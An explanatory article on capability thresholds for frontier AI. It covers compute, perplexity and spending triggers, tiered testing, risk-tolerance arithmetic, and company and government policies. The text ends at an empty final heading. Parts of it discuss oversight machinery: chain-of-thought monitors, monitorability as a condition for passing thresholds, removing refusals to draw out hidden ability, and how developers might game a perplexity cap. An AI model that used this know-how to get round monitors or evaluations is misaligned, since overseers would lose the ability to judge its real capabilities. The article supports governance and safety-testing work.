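# Common Testing Protocols Triggered by AI Capability Thresholds, and How the Thresholds Are Set

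## What is a capability threshold, and what happens when a model crosses one?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model that triggers a specified action. The ability is usually dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks unaided. The action may be further testing, stronger safeguards, a delayed release or a halt to training. AI companies began writing such thresholds into their policies in 2023, and governments have since set their own thresholds and attached duties to them. Companies and governments still measure in different ways, so some researchers have proposed common testing protocols, a single set of rules for testing any developer's model once it reaches an agreed level.

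The thresholds concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. How near is a matter of convention. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself includes models up to a year behind the state of the art, and counts whole systems as well as models alone. Under either definition, a model that nobody improves will stop counting as a frontier model within a year or so.

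An evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) uses the term for tests designed to detect dangerous capabilities. Such tests range from multiple-choice exams to controlled experiments that compare how well people of similar expertise do a task with and without the model. A testing protocol is a set of written rules that specify which tests to run, when to run them, who runs them, how hard the testers must work to draw out the model's full ability, and how they judge the result. Without such rules, two laboratories can use identical questions and still get scores that aren't comparable, because one gave the model a search tool and fifty attempts and the other gave it a single attempt.

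### Following one model through

Take an invented model, Heron, in training at a company whose policy follows the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. (Both companies have rewritten those policies since, but the early versions set out the machinery plainly.)

The first trigger for testing Heron is easy to check and requires no knowledge of the model's dangers. Anthropic's 2023 policy required testing after every fourfold increase in a model's effective compute, even in the middle of training. It also required testing every three months, to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning, which is extra training on top of the main run. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training. Effective compute also accounts for better training methods, so a company that doubles its efficiency is treated as having doubled its compute.

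Heron's effective compute has quadrupled since the last round, so the testers begin with a quick test, such as multiple-choice questions on laboratory methods that a weapon-maker would need. If Heron does badly, they stop testing and training continues. If it does well, they move to slower, more thorough tests. They also have to get around Heron's refusals, because developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a refusal can look like ignorance in the test results. The model still has the underlying knowledge, and Anthropic estimated that someone with a stolen model could almost certainly fine-tune such safeguards away for less than 1 percent of the original training cost.

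Testers set the pass mark below the level that worries them, because a model's ability can keep rising between tests. Anthropic aimed to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold buffer between the pass mark and the dangerous level. If a model just passes the test at an effective compute of *C*, the dangerous level is about 6*C*. In the worst case, Heron narrowly misses the mark at a little under *C* and is next tested at almost 4*C*. The testers catch it then, while its effective compute is still a factor of about 6/4 = 1.5 below the dangerous level.

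The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had a sixfold interval between tests and a buffer of at least sixfold, so the same worst case could leave no margin. Both calculations assume that ability rises fairly predictably with compute, but Anthropic warned in its own policy that this may not hold partway through a training run.

Suppose Heron passes, which is the bad result. What came next under Anthropic's 2023 policy depended on what the company had ready and how far the model had gone:

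- If the company already had the next level's protections against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it would make sure they were active and continue training.
- If it did not, it would pause training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. After a false alarm, it would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming.
- If the alarm was genuine, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next safety level and put the protections in place.
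- If Heron had already gone past the dangerous level, the company would lock down the weights at once, and a group including the chief executive and the head of information security would decide whether to delete them.

Under another rule, if later tests showed that the company had underestimated the capabilities of a model already on sale, it would stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for emergencies.

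A model that crosses a capability threshold can still be released. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds, applied in sequence. The first, an "enabling capability" threshold, marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without extra safeguards. The second, an "acceptable deployment" threshold, concerns the risk that remains with those safeguards in place.

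Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards and once after. It would release a model only if the grade after safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that grade was high or below. For example, if safeguards lowered a model's grade from high to medium, OpenAI could release it. If the grade stayed at high, OpenAI could keep developing the model but could not release it.

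The last possible step is a report to government. Google wrote in 2024 that it was exploring policies for alerting outside bodies when a model met its evaluation thresholds. The United States now has a scheme for models with advanced cyber abilities under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). According to *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (National Law Review, 2026), two federal security agencies are to develop a classified benchmarking process, and a model that meets its threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government would then invite Heron's developer to give it up to 30 days of access before release, though the developer could decline.

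### What starts the tests and what the tests look for

The word "threshold" has two meanings in Heron's story, and people often confuse them. It can mean the trigger for testing, which was the fourfold rise in compute, or the level of ability the testers were looking for, which was being able to help make a weapon. A trigger has to be easy to check because the company applies it to every model, and a false alarm leads only to an extra round of tests. Measuring the level of ability can take a lot of work, but a mistake there means a dangerous release or a needless halt.

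The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* distinguishes training compute from capability: training compute "could serve as one of several triggers for more direct evaluation of model capabilities". On that view, exceeding a compute limit is only a reason to examine a model more closely. A model below the limit may still be dangerous.

Triggers can be based on things other than compute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy in which a model counts as "notably capable" once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated. A measured ability can also be a trigger, as in the American scheme, which uses a cyber benchmark result to identify the models that the government would like to see early. A testing protocol triggered by a capability threshold would work similarly, using a first measurement that takes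 fairly few resources to decide which models go through the fuller tests.

A capability threshold is also easy to confuse with the earlier warning point that provides a safety buffer. Google calls its capability thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes "early warning evaluations" that alert the company when a model is approaching one. A model that triggers an alert may still be well short of the critical level, so a news report that a model has "hit a threshold" is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two the writer means.

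### Four kinds of threshold

Developers and regulators have drawn these lines in different units. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four.

A compute threshold is a limit on the computing resources used to train a model. Compute is easy to measure, and it serves as a proxy for ability because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable.

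A capability threshold describes an ability that would pose an unacceptable risk without safeguards. The Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

A risk threshold is a limit on estimated harm, usually expressed as a probability and a severity, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money. Aviation regulators set such limits for catastrophic failures per flight hour, but AI developers lack the kind of long failure records that those regulators can use.

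An outcome threshold starts with an intolerable result and scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause it. Testers then check whether the model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

Risk is presumably what everyone cares about, and the other three are ways to estimate it from the available evidence. The Frontier Model Forum considers compute at best an initial filter, since a small model may have a harmful ability and a large one may have none. It regards risk thresholds as the most direct but too hard to estimate for now. That leaves capability thresholds as a workable compromise, and they were the most common kind in company frameworks when the Forum wrote. The Forum represents the companies that would have to comply, so its judgment of what is workable is not neutral. It admits that a model's abilities are weak evidence of how people will use it after release. The same skill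 in biology is more worrying in a model that anyone can download and modify than in one open only to vetted researchers.

### From company policy to government rule

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish a "responsible scaling policy", an idea it credits to the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, but its higher levels described systems nobody had yet built. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and called its estimates of the levels "speculative". Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. By June 2025, after companies had signed commitments at a summit in Seoul, more than a dozen developers had frameworks. Governments began with thresholds for training compute, which were easier to write into a rule than thresholds for capability.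 *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known figures: 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the European Union's AI Act, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and 10<sup>26</sup> for reporting under the American Executive Order 14110. The United States turned to measured capability, at least for cyber, with its order of June 2026.

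### Why anyone wants a common protocol

The most immediate reason is comparison. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that companies often rely on private, internal tests, so outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. The thresholds also differ. The paper cites a survey by METR, a research organisation, in which 9 of 12 published policies contained capability thresholds and 8 contained conditions for halting development. Even when two companies worry about the same danger, one may define its threshold by what the model can do and the other by the harm that would follow, so the same model can cross one company's threshold but not the other's.

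A common protocol could also spare developers and governments from repeating work. A company may release one model in dozens of countries, and if each government required its own tests, the company would go through much the same testing many times. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, describes laboratories' safety-testing protocols as "rarely interoperable" and notes that the data seldom leaves the organisation that produced it. It also observes that models now change weekly, so an annual certificate is soon out of date. How much work a shared protocol would save depends on how many governments come to require tests and whether they would accept one another's results.

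A developer that pauses to build safeguards also loses time to competitors that do not. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company's thresholds are weak or cannot be checked, other companies face pressure to match them. Companies' policies suggest that they feel this pressure. In 2023 Anthropic refused to measure its models against what rivals' language models already made possible, saying it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and reserved any substantial loosening of its rules for an extreme emergency. By mid-2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported, Anthropic's policy allowed it to reconsider its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, though Anthropic promised to stay more cautious than that developer. OpenAI and Google had comparable clauses.

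Such clauses are understandable for any one company, but the Forum warns that measuring each model only against what is already available can lead to "risk creep". Each release adds a little risk, and the total keeps growing even though no single release adds enough to cross a threshold. A baseline fixed at a past date avoids this, but a company that sticks to one on its own may fall behind less careful rivals. The Forum doubts that developers could maintain a fixed baseline without industry-wide or international standards.

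Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold and a shared procedure for measuring it, with companies free to set stricter limits. A shared procedure would make results comparable even if every company kept its own limits. Relieving the competitive pressure would require an enforced common minimum, and Anterola and colleagues accept that enforcement would need an oversight body with audit powers. As of October 2026, there appears to be no binding international protocol of this kind, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports no single, universally accepted set of thresholds on which to build one.

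## What should trigger the tests: training compute, general ability or a dangerous capability?

No government could run thorough tests on every AI model, so a common protocol has to start with a rule for choosing which ones to test. A good rule would pick out the dangerous models, let developers know before training ends whether their model will meet it, and allow outsiders to check. Developers need the early notice so they can protect a model's weights before they become worth stealing. Outside checks matter because the company applying the rule is also the one whose model would be tested. None of the rules proposed so far does well on all three criteria.

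### Training compute

Engineers usually estimate the compute used to train a language model with one line of arithmetic:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Predicting a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, that gives

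6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations,

which is just over the European Union's line of 10<sup>25</sup>. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and only that fraction belongs in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 30 billion of them at a time, trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes to just 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

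The developer has to settle these numbers before it books the hardware, so it knows the training compute in advance. An outsider can estimate it fairly well from the hardware. If a chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and manages 40 percent of that in practice, a run of 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations needs 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> chip-seconds, or 10,000 chips for about 35 days. A developer that rents its chips would find it hard to hide a run of that size from the company supplying them.

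In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for using compute because it correlates with ability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They wanted it used only as a first filter to identify models that regulators should examine more closely, and warned against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker countered that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that nobody is good at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Llama's training used about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's about 3.5 trillion, so by the formula Llama took about a fifth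 of the compute. Hooker preferred thresholds that are updated as the field changes and that combine compute with other measures.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Hooker's examples would rule out using compute as a measure of danger, but Heim and Koessler propose it only as a filter. The examples are still a problem for a filter, because it is useful only if few dangerous models fall below the threshold, and every gain in efficiency allows more capable models to fall below it.

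Changes in how developers build models have since made this worse. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. In the first reasoning models, this stage may have added only about 1 percent to the cost of training. It taught the models to make good use of a much longer chain of thought (the working a model writes out before it answers), about 30 times longer in one comparison. The extra computation happens each time someone uses the model, so a count of training operations leaves it out. A model that looked harmless when testers ran it on a small budget may give dangerous help to a user with a large one.

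Distillation means training a small model (the student) on the answers of a larger one (the teacher). A hypothetical student with 30 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would require 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Fine-tuning it on 5 billion tokens of the teacher's worked answers would add 9 × 10<sup>20</sup>, or 1/2,000 of the original training compute. The student may pick up much of the teacher's skill on the problems covered, yet its total compute would still be far below a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A regulator could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but it would first have to identify the teacher.

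### Distance from the best models

A rule based on general ability avoids some of these problems. The cut-off in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a year behind the state of the art, moves without anyone amending a law, and it catches efficient models that a compute rule would miss. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, listed Alibaba's QwQ-32B among the notable frontier models of March 2025. Alibaba had trained the underlying 32-billion-parameter base model on about 18 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a third of the European threshold.

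*Frontier AI Auditing* also bases the depth of scrutiny on how close a company is to the frontier. It recommends its first level of assurance, the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general. For the companies closest to the frontier, the near-term goal is a second level, where auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. The paper recommends periodic deep reviews whether or not there is a new, more capable model, with extra reviews after events such as a release or a serious incident and automated monitoring in between. Findings would lapse once their assumptions stopped holding. Audits would cover the whole company, because a model can do harm before anyone outside has access to it.

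Outsiders can compare released models on public benchmarks, but not models that a company keeps to itself, and even the developer can't be sure how a model will compare until training ends. Distance from the frontier is also a poor guide to danger. A model that could help an amateur make a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to in 2028, when it may be two years behind the best models and no longer covered by the rule. Deciding whether a model is "a year behind" requires a scale, and benchmarks make a poor one because models keep reaching the maximum scores.

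### Perplexity as a common scale

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a scale for comparing models. In the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The measure applies to the base model, which has been through pretraining but not the later training that turns it into a product. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text.

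To calculate perplexity, testers take a text that the model has not trained on and note the probability *p* that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p<sub>N</sub>*) / *N* )

Suppose the model gave the text's four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386, −0.693 and −1.386, which average −1.040, so the perplexity is exp(1.040), or 2.83. On average, the model did as well as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI published its scores as log-perplexity (also called cross-entropy loss), which is 1.04 in this example.

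The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the main points on OpenAI's scale. The middle column here converts them to perplexity, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4: productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| below 0.8 | below 2.23 | "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
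| about 0.76 | 2.14 | answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 1.97 to 2.01 | further new abilities expected, of unknown kind |

As a trigger, perplexity has a real advantage in timing. A developer can follow it throughout a training run and can often forecast it beforehand. In its technical report on GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI described predicting that model's final loss on internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Perplexity also reflects better training methods, which a count of operations ignores. A METR employee, speaking personally, made this point in a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026): since much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, perplexity is "directionally much better than just compute". (The employee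 wasn't sure it was exactly the right measure.)

Pachocki's own argument was that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. If so, a list of dangerous-capability tests will always have gaps, while a rising score on a general measure is at least a sign that new abilities may be coming. But the same unpredictability makes it hard to decide where on the scale to set a limit.

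He proposed a limit on development, which goes further than a trigger for tests. Developers would commit not to pass an agreed point, set by perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI systems had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. On 30 November OpenAI followed with a more general post, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, attributes to chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people, to be revised as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The test for the first threshold would be monitorability,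 meaning how well people can still follow what a model is doing. They wanted perplexity used "alongside other evaluations". A common protocol could use perplexity just to decide when fuller tests begin.

#### Comparing scores between laboratories

Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses, according to Mint's *Explained*, the first being that laboratories use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data. OpenAI's scores come from a fixed sample of its own company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A model trained heavily on code would do well on that sample without necessarily being better at anything else. The choice of text also matters more generally. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected to reporting a single perplexity figure for a mixed body of text, and built a benchmark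 that covers 546 domains.

Laboratories also split text into tokens differently. A tokenizer that makes fewer, longer tokens leaves more to predict at each step, which raises the perplexity of an equally good model. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by using the total loss over the whole text. Suppose model A splits a passage into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 2.6, while model B splits it into 80 and has a perplexity of 3.0. B predicted the passage better despite its higher perplexity, because its total loss is 80 × ln 3.0 = 87.9 and A's is 100 × ln 2.6 = 95.6. Spread over A's 100 tokens, B's loss gives a perplexity of 2.41, compared with A's 2.6.

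The tokenizer problem is therefore fixable. Laboratories could perhaps also fix the problem of different texts by agreeing on a neutral sample written after all their models had finished training. But OpenAI's existing graph may have the tokenizer problem. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published scores do not correct for the change.

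#### Gains that perplexity misses

A harder problem is that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning. The exception was the larger GPT-4.5, whose release was widely seen as disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A perplexity limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's score would therefore probably have caught GPT-4.5 and might have missed GPT-5.2.

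*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much general ability improves when the base model's perplexity stays the same. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the perplexity of their base models on text from after their training. He then fitted a linear model that predicts each reasoning model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent.

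If that carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that it may not. The models in his sample come from developers who were free to improve pretraining too, and companies under a cap would presumably put all their effort into the methods it didn't cover. His result does weaken the complaint that newer models look better on OpenAI's graph because they train on more code. Scores on web text, code and miscellaneous data correlated strongly, and his estimate hardly depended on which he used.

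#### Checking the figures, and choosing one

Nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce its scores, because that would take both the private code and the base models. A perplexity limit would also give developers a reason to want worse test scores, when they normally want the best they can get. Ivanov gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is. Developers might find subtler ways to worsen their scores. Inspectors would need to run the base model themselves, with some assurance that the company had built its product on it.

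Log-perplexity also can't reach zero, because some of any text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows how low it can go. Pachocki expects that small reductions near this floor will mean larger leaps in ability. To take two invented floors, moving from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 percent of the remaining avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but only 13 percent if it were 0.3. Evenly spaced limits on the scale would therefore not represent equal steps in ability.

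OpenAI has not proposed a specific perplexity limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also left open what the safety milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it. According to Constantin, the later post from Altman and Brockman did not fill these gaps. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless welcomed the disclosure and called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit. Perplexity looks better than compute for following one company's base models over time, but a rule for several companies would first need the shared text and the inspectors.

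### A test for the danger itself

The most direct trigger is the dangerous ability. If the worry is a model that can break into well-defended networks, testers can give it well-defended networks to break into. A small distilled model and a very large one face the same tasks, and it makes no difference whether the skill came from pretraining or from reasoning. (Someone still has to decide how much skill is too much, which is a separate problem.)

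The drawback is timing, because the model has to exist before anyone can test it. Thorough testing also takes specialists, secure facilities and sometimes controlled trials with human participants. Each result applies to a particular model with particular tools, so better tools can make the result obsolete without any retraining. Outsiders can repeat the work only if the developer gives them access, probably including a version without the usual refusals. Testers can only look for dangers that somebody has thought of, which is why Pachocki wanted a general measure.

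For these reasons, a full dangerous-capability test makes a poor trigger, but a short one may work better. The American scheme for covered frontier models uses a short test, its classified cyber benchmark, as a trigger, although it deals with only one kind of danger.

### Revenue and spending

Regulators could also base the trigger on the developer's spending. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for rules that apply to companies spending very large sums on AI research, whatever the properties of any one model. A company would know before it began a training run that the rules covered it. Accountants already audit revenue and spending, so checking whether a company met the threshold would be fairly easy. The rules would also cover models that the company uses only internally.

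Spending seems a better trigger than revenue, since a laboratory funded by investors can train a frontier model before it has sold anything. Both are poor measures of how dangerous a particular model is. A rich company would have to submit its harmless models, while a small team could fine-tune a powerful downloadable model and stay well below the threshold. A spending rule is better for deciding which companies must have testers, security staff and a safety framework than for deciding which models to test.

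Bommasani and colleagues argue more generally that a threshold should follow from the policy's purpose. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and give training compute and the number of users as examples. The number of users is a sensible basis for deciding who must report accidents, since more users means more people exposed, but it is useless for deciding on tests before release, when the model has no users. They want governments to be able to replace the measure as well as update the cutoff, and compute's record as a measure since 2024 suggests they are right.

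### Two stages, and the cost of getting the first one wrong

Most of these difficulties ease if a simple first measure, such as compute, spending or a short benchmark, only determines which models get fuller tests. Heim and Koessler intended compute to be used this way, and the two-stage approach resembles the sequence of quick and thorough tests that Anthropic used in 2023.

Missing a dangerous model at the first stage is more serious than raising a false alarm, which only leads to an extra round of tests. A missed model never reaches the second stage, so the error may come to light only through an accident or an attack.

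A simple calculation shows how low this pushes the first line. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *q* the chance that thorough tests would detect it, *c* the cost of those tests and *L* the harm that detection would prevent. Testing is worth the cost when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

As an illustration, if testing a model costs $2 million, a dangerous model would cause $10 billion in preventable harm, and the tests catch half of all dangerous models, it pays to test any model with more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of being dangerous. With numbers like these, the first stage should flag many models that turn out to be safe. It should also flag any model that meets at least one of several criteria, such as training compute or closeness in ability to the best models. A distilled model that falls below the compute threshold might then still be caught by the ability threshold.

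However, the calculation assumes there are enough testers, and a rule that sends them too many models can make them miss more dangerous ones. Suppose three dangerous models are in circulation. A wide rule selects 60 models, including all three, and a narrow rule selects 20, including two of them. The testers have time to test 20 models properly, and at that workload they catch half of the dangerous ones they test, so under the narrow rule they find one on average. If testing 60 models lowers their success rate to one in five, they find an average of 0.6 under the wide rule.

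## How is the level of a dangerous-capability threshold chosen?

Ideally, a dangerous-capability threshold would be based on how much harm society is prepared to tolerate. Most companies have instead described a capability that worries them without saying how much harm would be tolerable, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the threshold is too high or too low.

### From a harm to a line

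*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. A company or regulator first states how much risk it will accept. It then maps the ways a model could lead to harm and looks for the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit.

The first step in setting a threshold is choosing which harm it should cover. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts a capability as relevant only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring a danger to be measurable is practical, but it leaves dangers that nobody knows how to measure without a threshold.

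The rest is easier to follow with numbers, all of them invented. Suppose analysts expect biological attacks by amateurs to kill 1,000 people in an average year without AI, and a government will tolerate 500 more. Let *B* be the harm without AI, *T* the tolerated increase and *u* the factor by which AI multiplies the harm. Then

*B* × *u* − *B* ≤ *T*, so *u* ≤ 1 + *T*/*B*

With these figures, *u* can be at most 1 + 500/1,000 = 1.5. The government states its tolerance in deaths because percentages can be misleading. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths.

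The next step is to find where amateurs fail now. Say an attack has five stages, and an amateur's chances of getting through them are:

| Stage | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Forming a workable plan | 90% |
| Obtaining materials | 50% |
| Producing enough of the agent | 5% |
| Preparing it for use | 20% |
| Releasing it | 50% |

Multiplied together, these give an overall chance of 0.225 percent. A model that made every plan workable would raise that by a factor of only 1/0.9 = 1.11, which is within the limit. A model that raised success at production from 5 to 10 percent would double it. The threshold therefore belongs on production, where a limit of 1.5 allows the success rate to rise to 7.5 percent. (If easy help also tempted more people to try, the line would have to be lower.)

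The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) recommends a similar search for bottlenecks, in which testers check whether a model does much better than other available resources at tasks such as generating ideas, acquiring materials, troubleshooting protocols and helping with release. The Forum also warns that information alone may not be enough, since an attacker still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials, so it would use its biology threshold mainly to prompt further assessment or safeguards.

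If the true baseline is instead 100 deaths a year, the same tolerance of 500 allows an uplift of 1 + 500/100 = 6 times, and the line for production moves from 7.5 percent to 30 percent. The line depends heavily on the baseline, which nobody knows well because large attacks are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency from past records.

Allowing too large a factor has very different consequences from allowing too small a one. If the government allows a factor of 6 and the true baseline is 1,000, AI could add 5,000 deaths a year, ten times the tolerated number. If it allows a factor of 1.5 and the true baseline is 100, AI adds at most 50, though developers may have to pay for unnecessary safeguards or hold back useful models. Koessler and colleagues recommend a margin of safety for this kind of uncertainty, with a larger margin where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. For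 instance, if the analysts could not rule out a baseline of 2,000, a cautious government would allow a factor of 1.25.

This margin is separate from the buffer that covers growth in a model's ability between tests. A developer can also build caution into its standard of proof, by adding protections when it can't rule out a dangerous capability instead of waiting for proof that the model has it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" critical cyber abilities in Astra, then an unreleased model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had not yet classified Astra as critical, but it paused any work on it that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

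### How much extra risk is tolerable, and who decides?

In the example, the government simply announced that it would tolerate 500 deaths. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries choose such figures in three main ways. Most seem to have copied the figure from another industry or country. Some look at the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving, and a few weigh costs against benefits.

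Despite this copying, the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people still varies by a factor of 100,000. It ranges from one in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

Regulators also disagree about how to treat very large disasters. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit for an accident that kills 10 × *N* people is a yearly probability of 10<sup>−5</sup>/*N*<sup>2</sup>. An accident that kills 10 people may have a probability of 1 in 100,000, but one that kills 1,000, a hundred times as many, must be 10,000 times less likely, at 1 in a billion. The invented tolerance of 500 expected deaths is no stricter for larger disasters, because it treats 500 deaths every year the same as 50,000 deaths once a century.

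AI companies have so far specified only how severe a harm would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes xAI's threshold for misuse as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither company gives a probability of such harm that it would accept. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, states that the company's main safety framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

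The tolerated amount of risk may also have to be divided among its sources. American launch regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three rocket hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the three. Similarly, if five AI developers each used up the whole tolerance of 500 deaths, they could together add as many as 2,500 deaths while each stayed within its own limit.

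#### Benefits to defenders

A dangerous ability may also be useful, and Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should always count the benefits when they set a limit, even if they refuse to consider those benefits once a model has exceeded the limit. Benefits are hard to measure. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of benefit to risk from aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. Revenue may understate the benefit of a scientific advance, which may be worth far more to the public than to the company that sells it.

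The clearest case is in cybersecurity, where OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical under its own framework, to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI reported that its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. They also developed working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes, and OpenAI sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches.

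An attacker could use the same ability to break into computers, so a threshold defined only by the ability cannot separate good uses from bad ones. The benefits seem a better argument for controlling who gets access than for raising the threshold. If the threshold had been higher, the extra safeguards would not have applied, and attackers would have gained along with defenders. Biology probably favours defenders less, because a software maker can distribute a fix in days, while a new vaccine takes much longer.

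#### Who should set the limit

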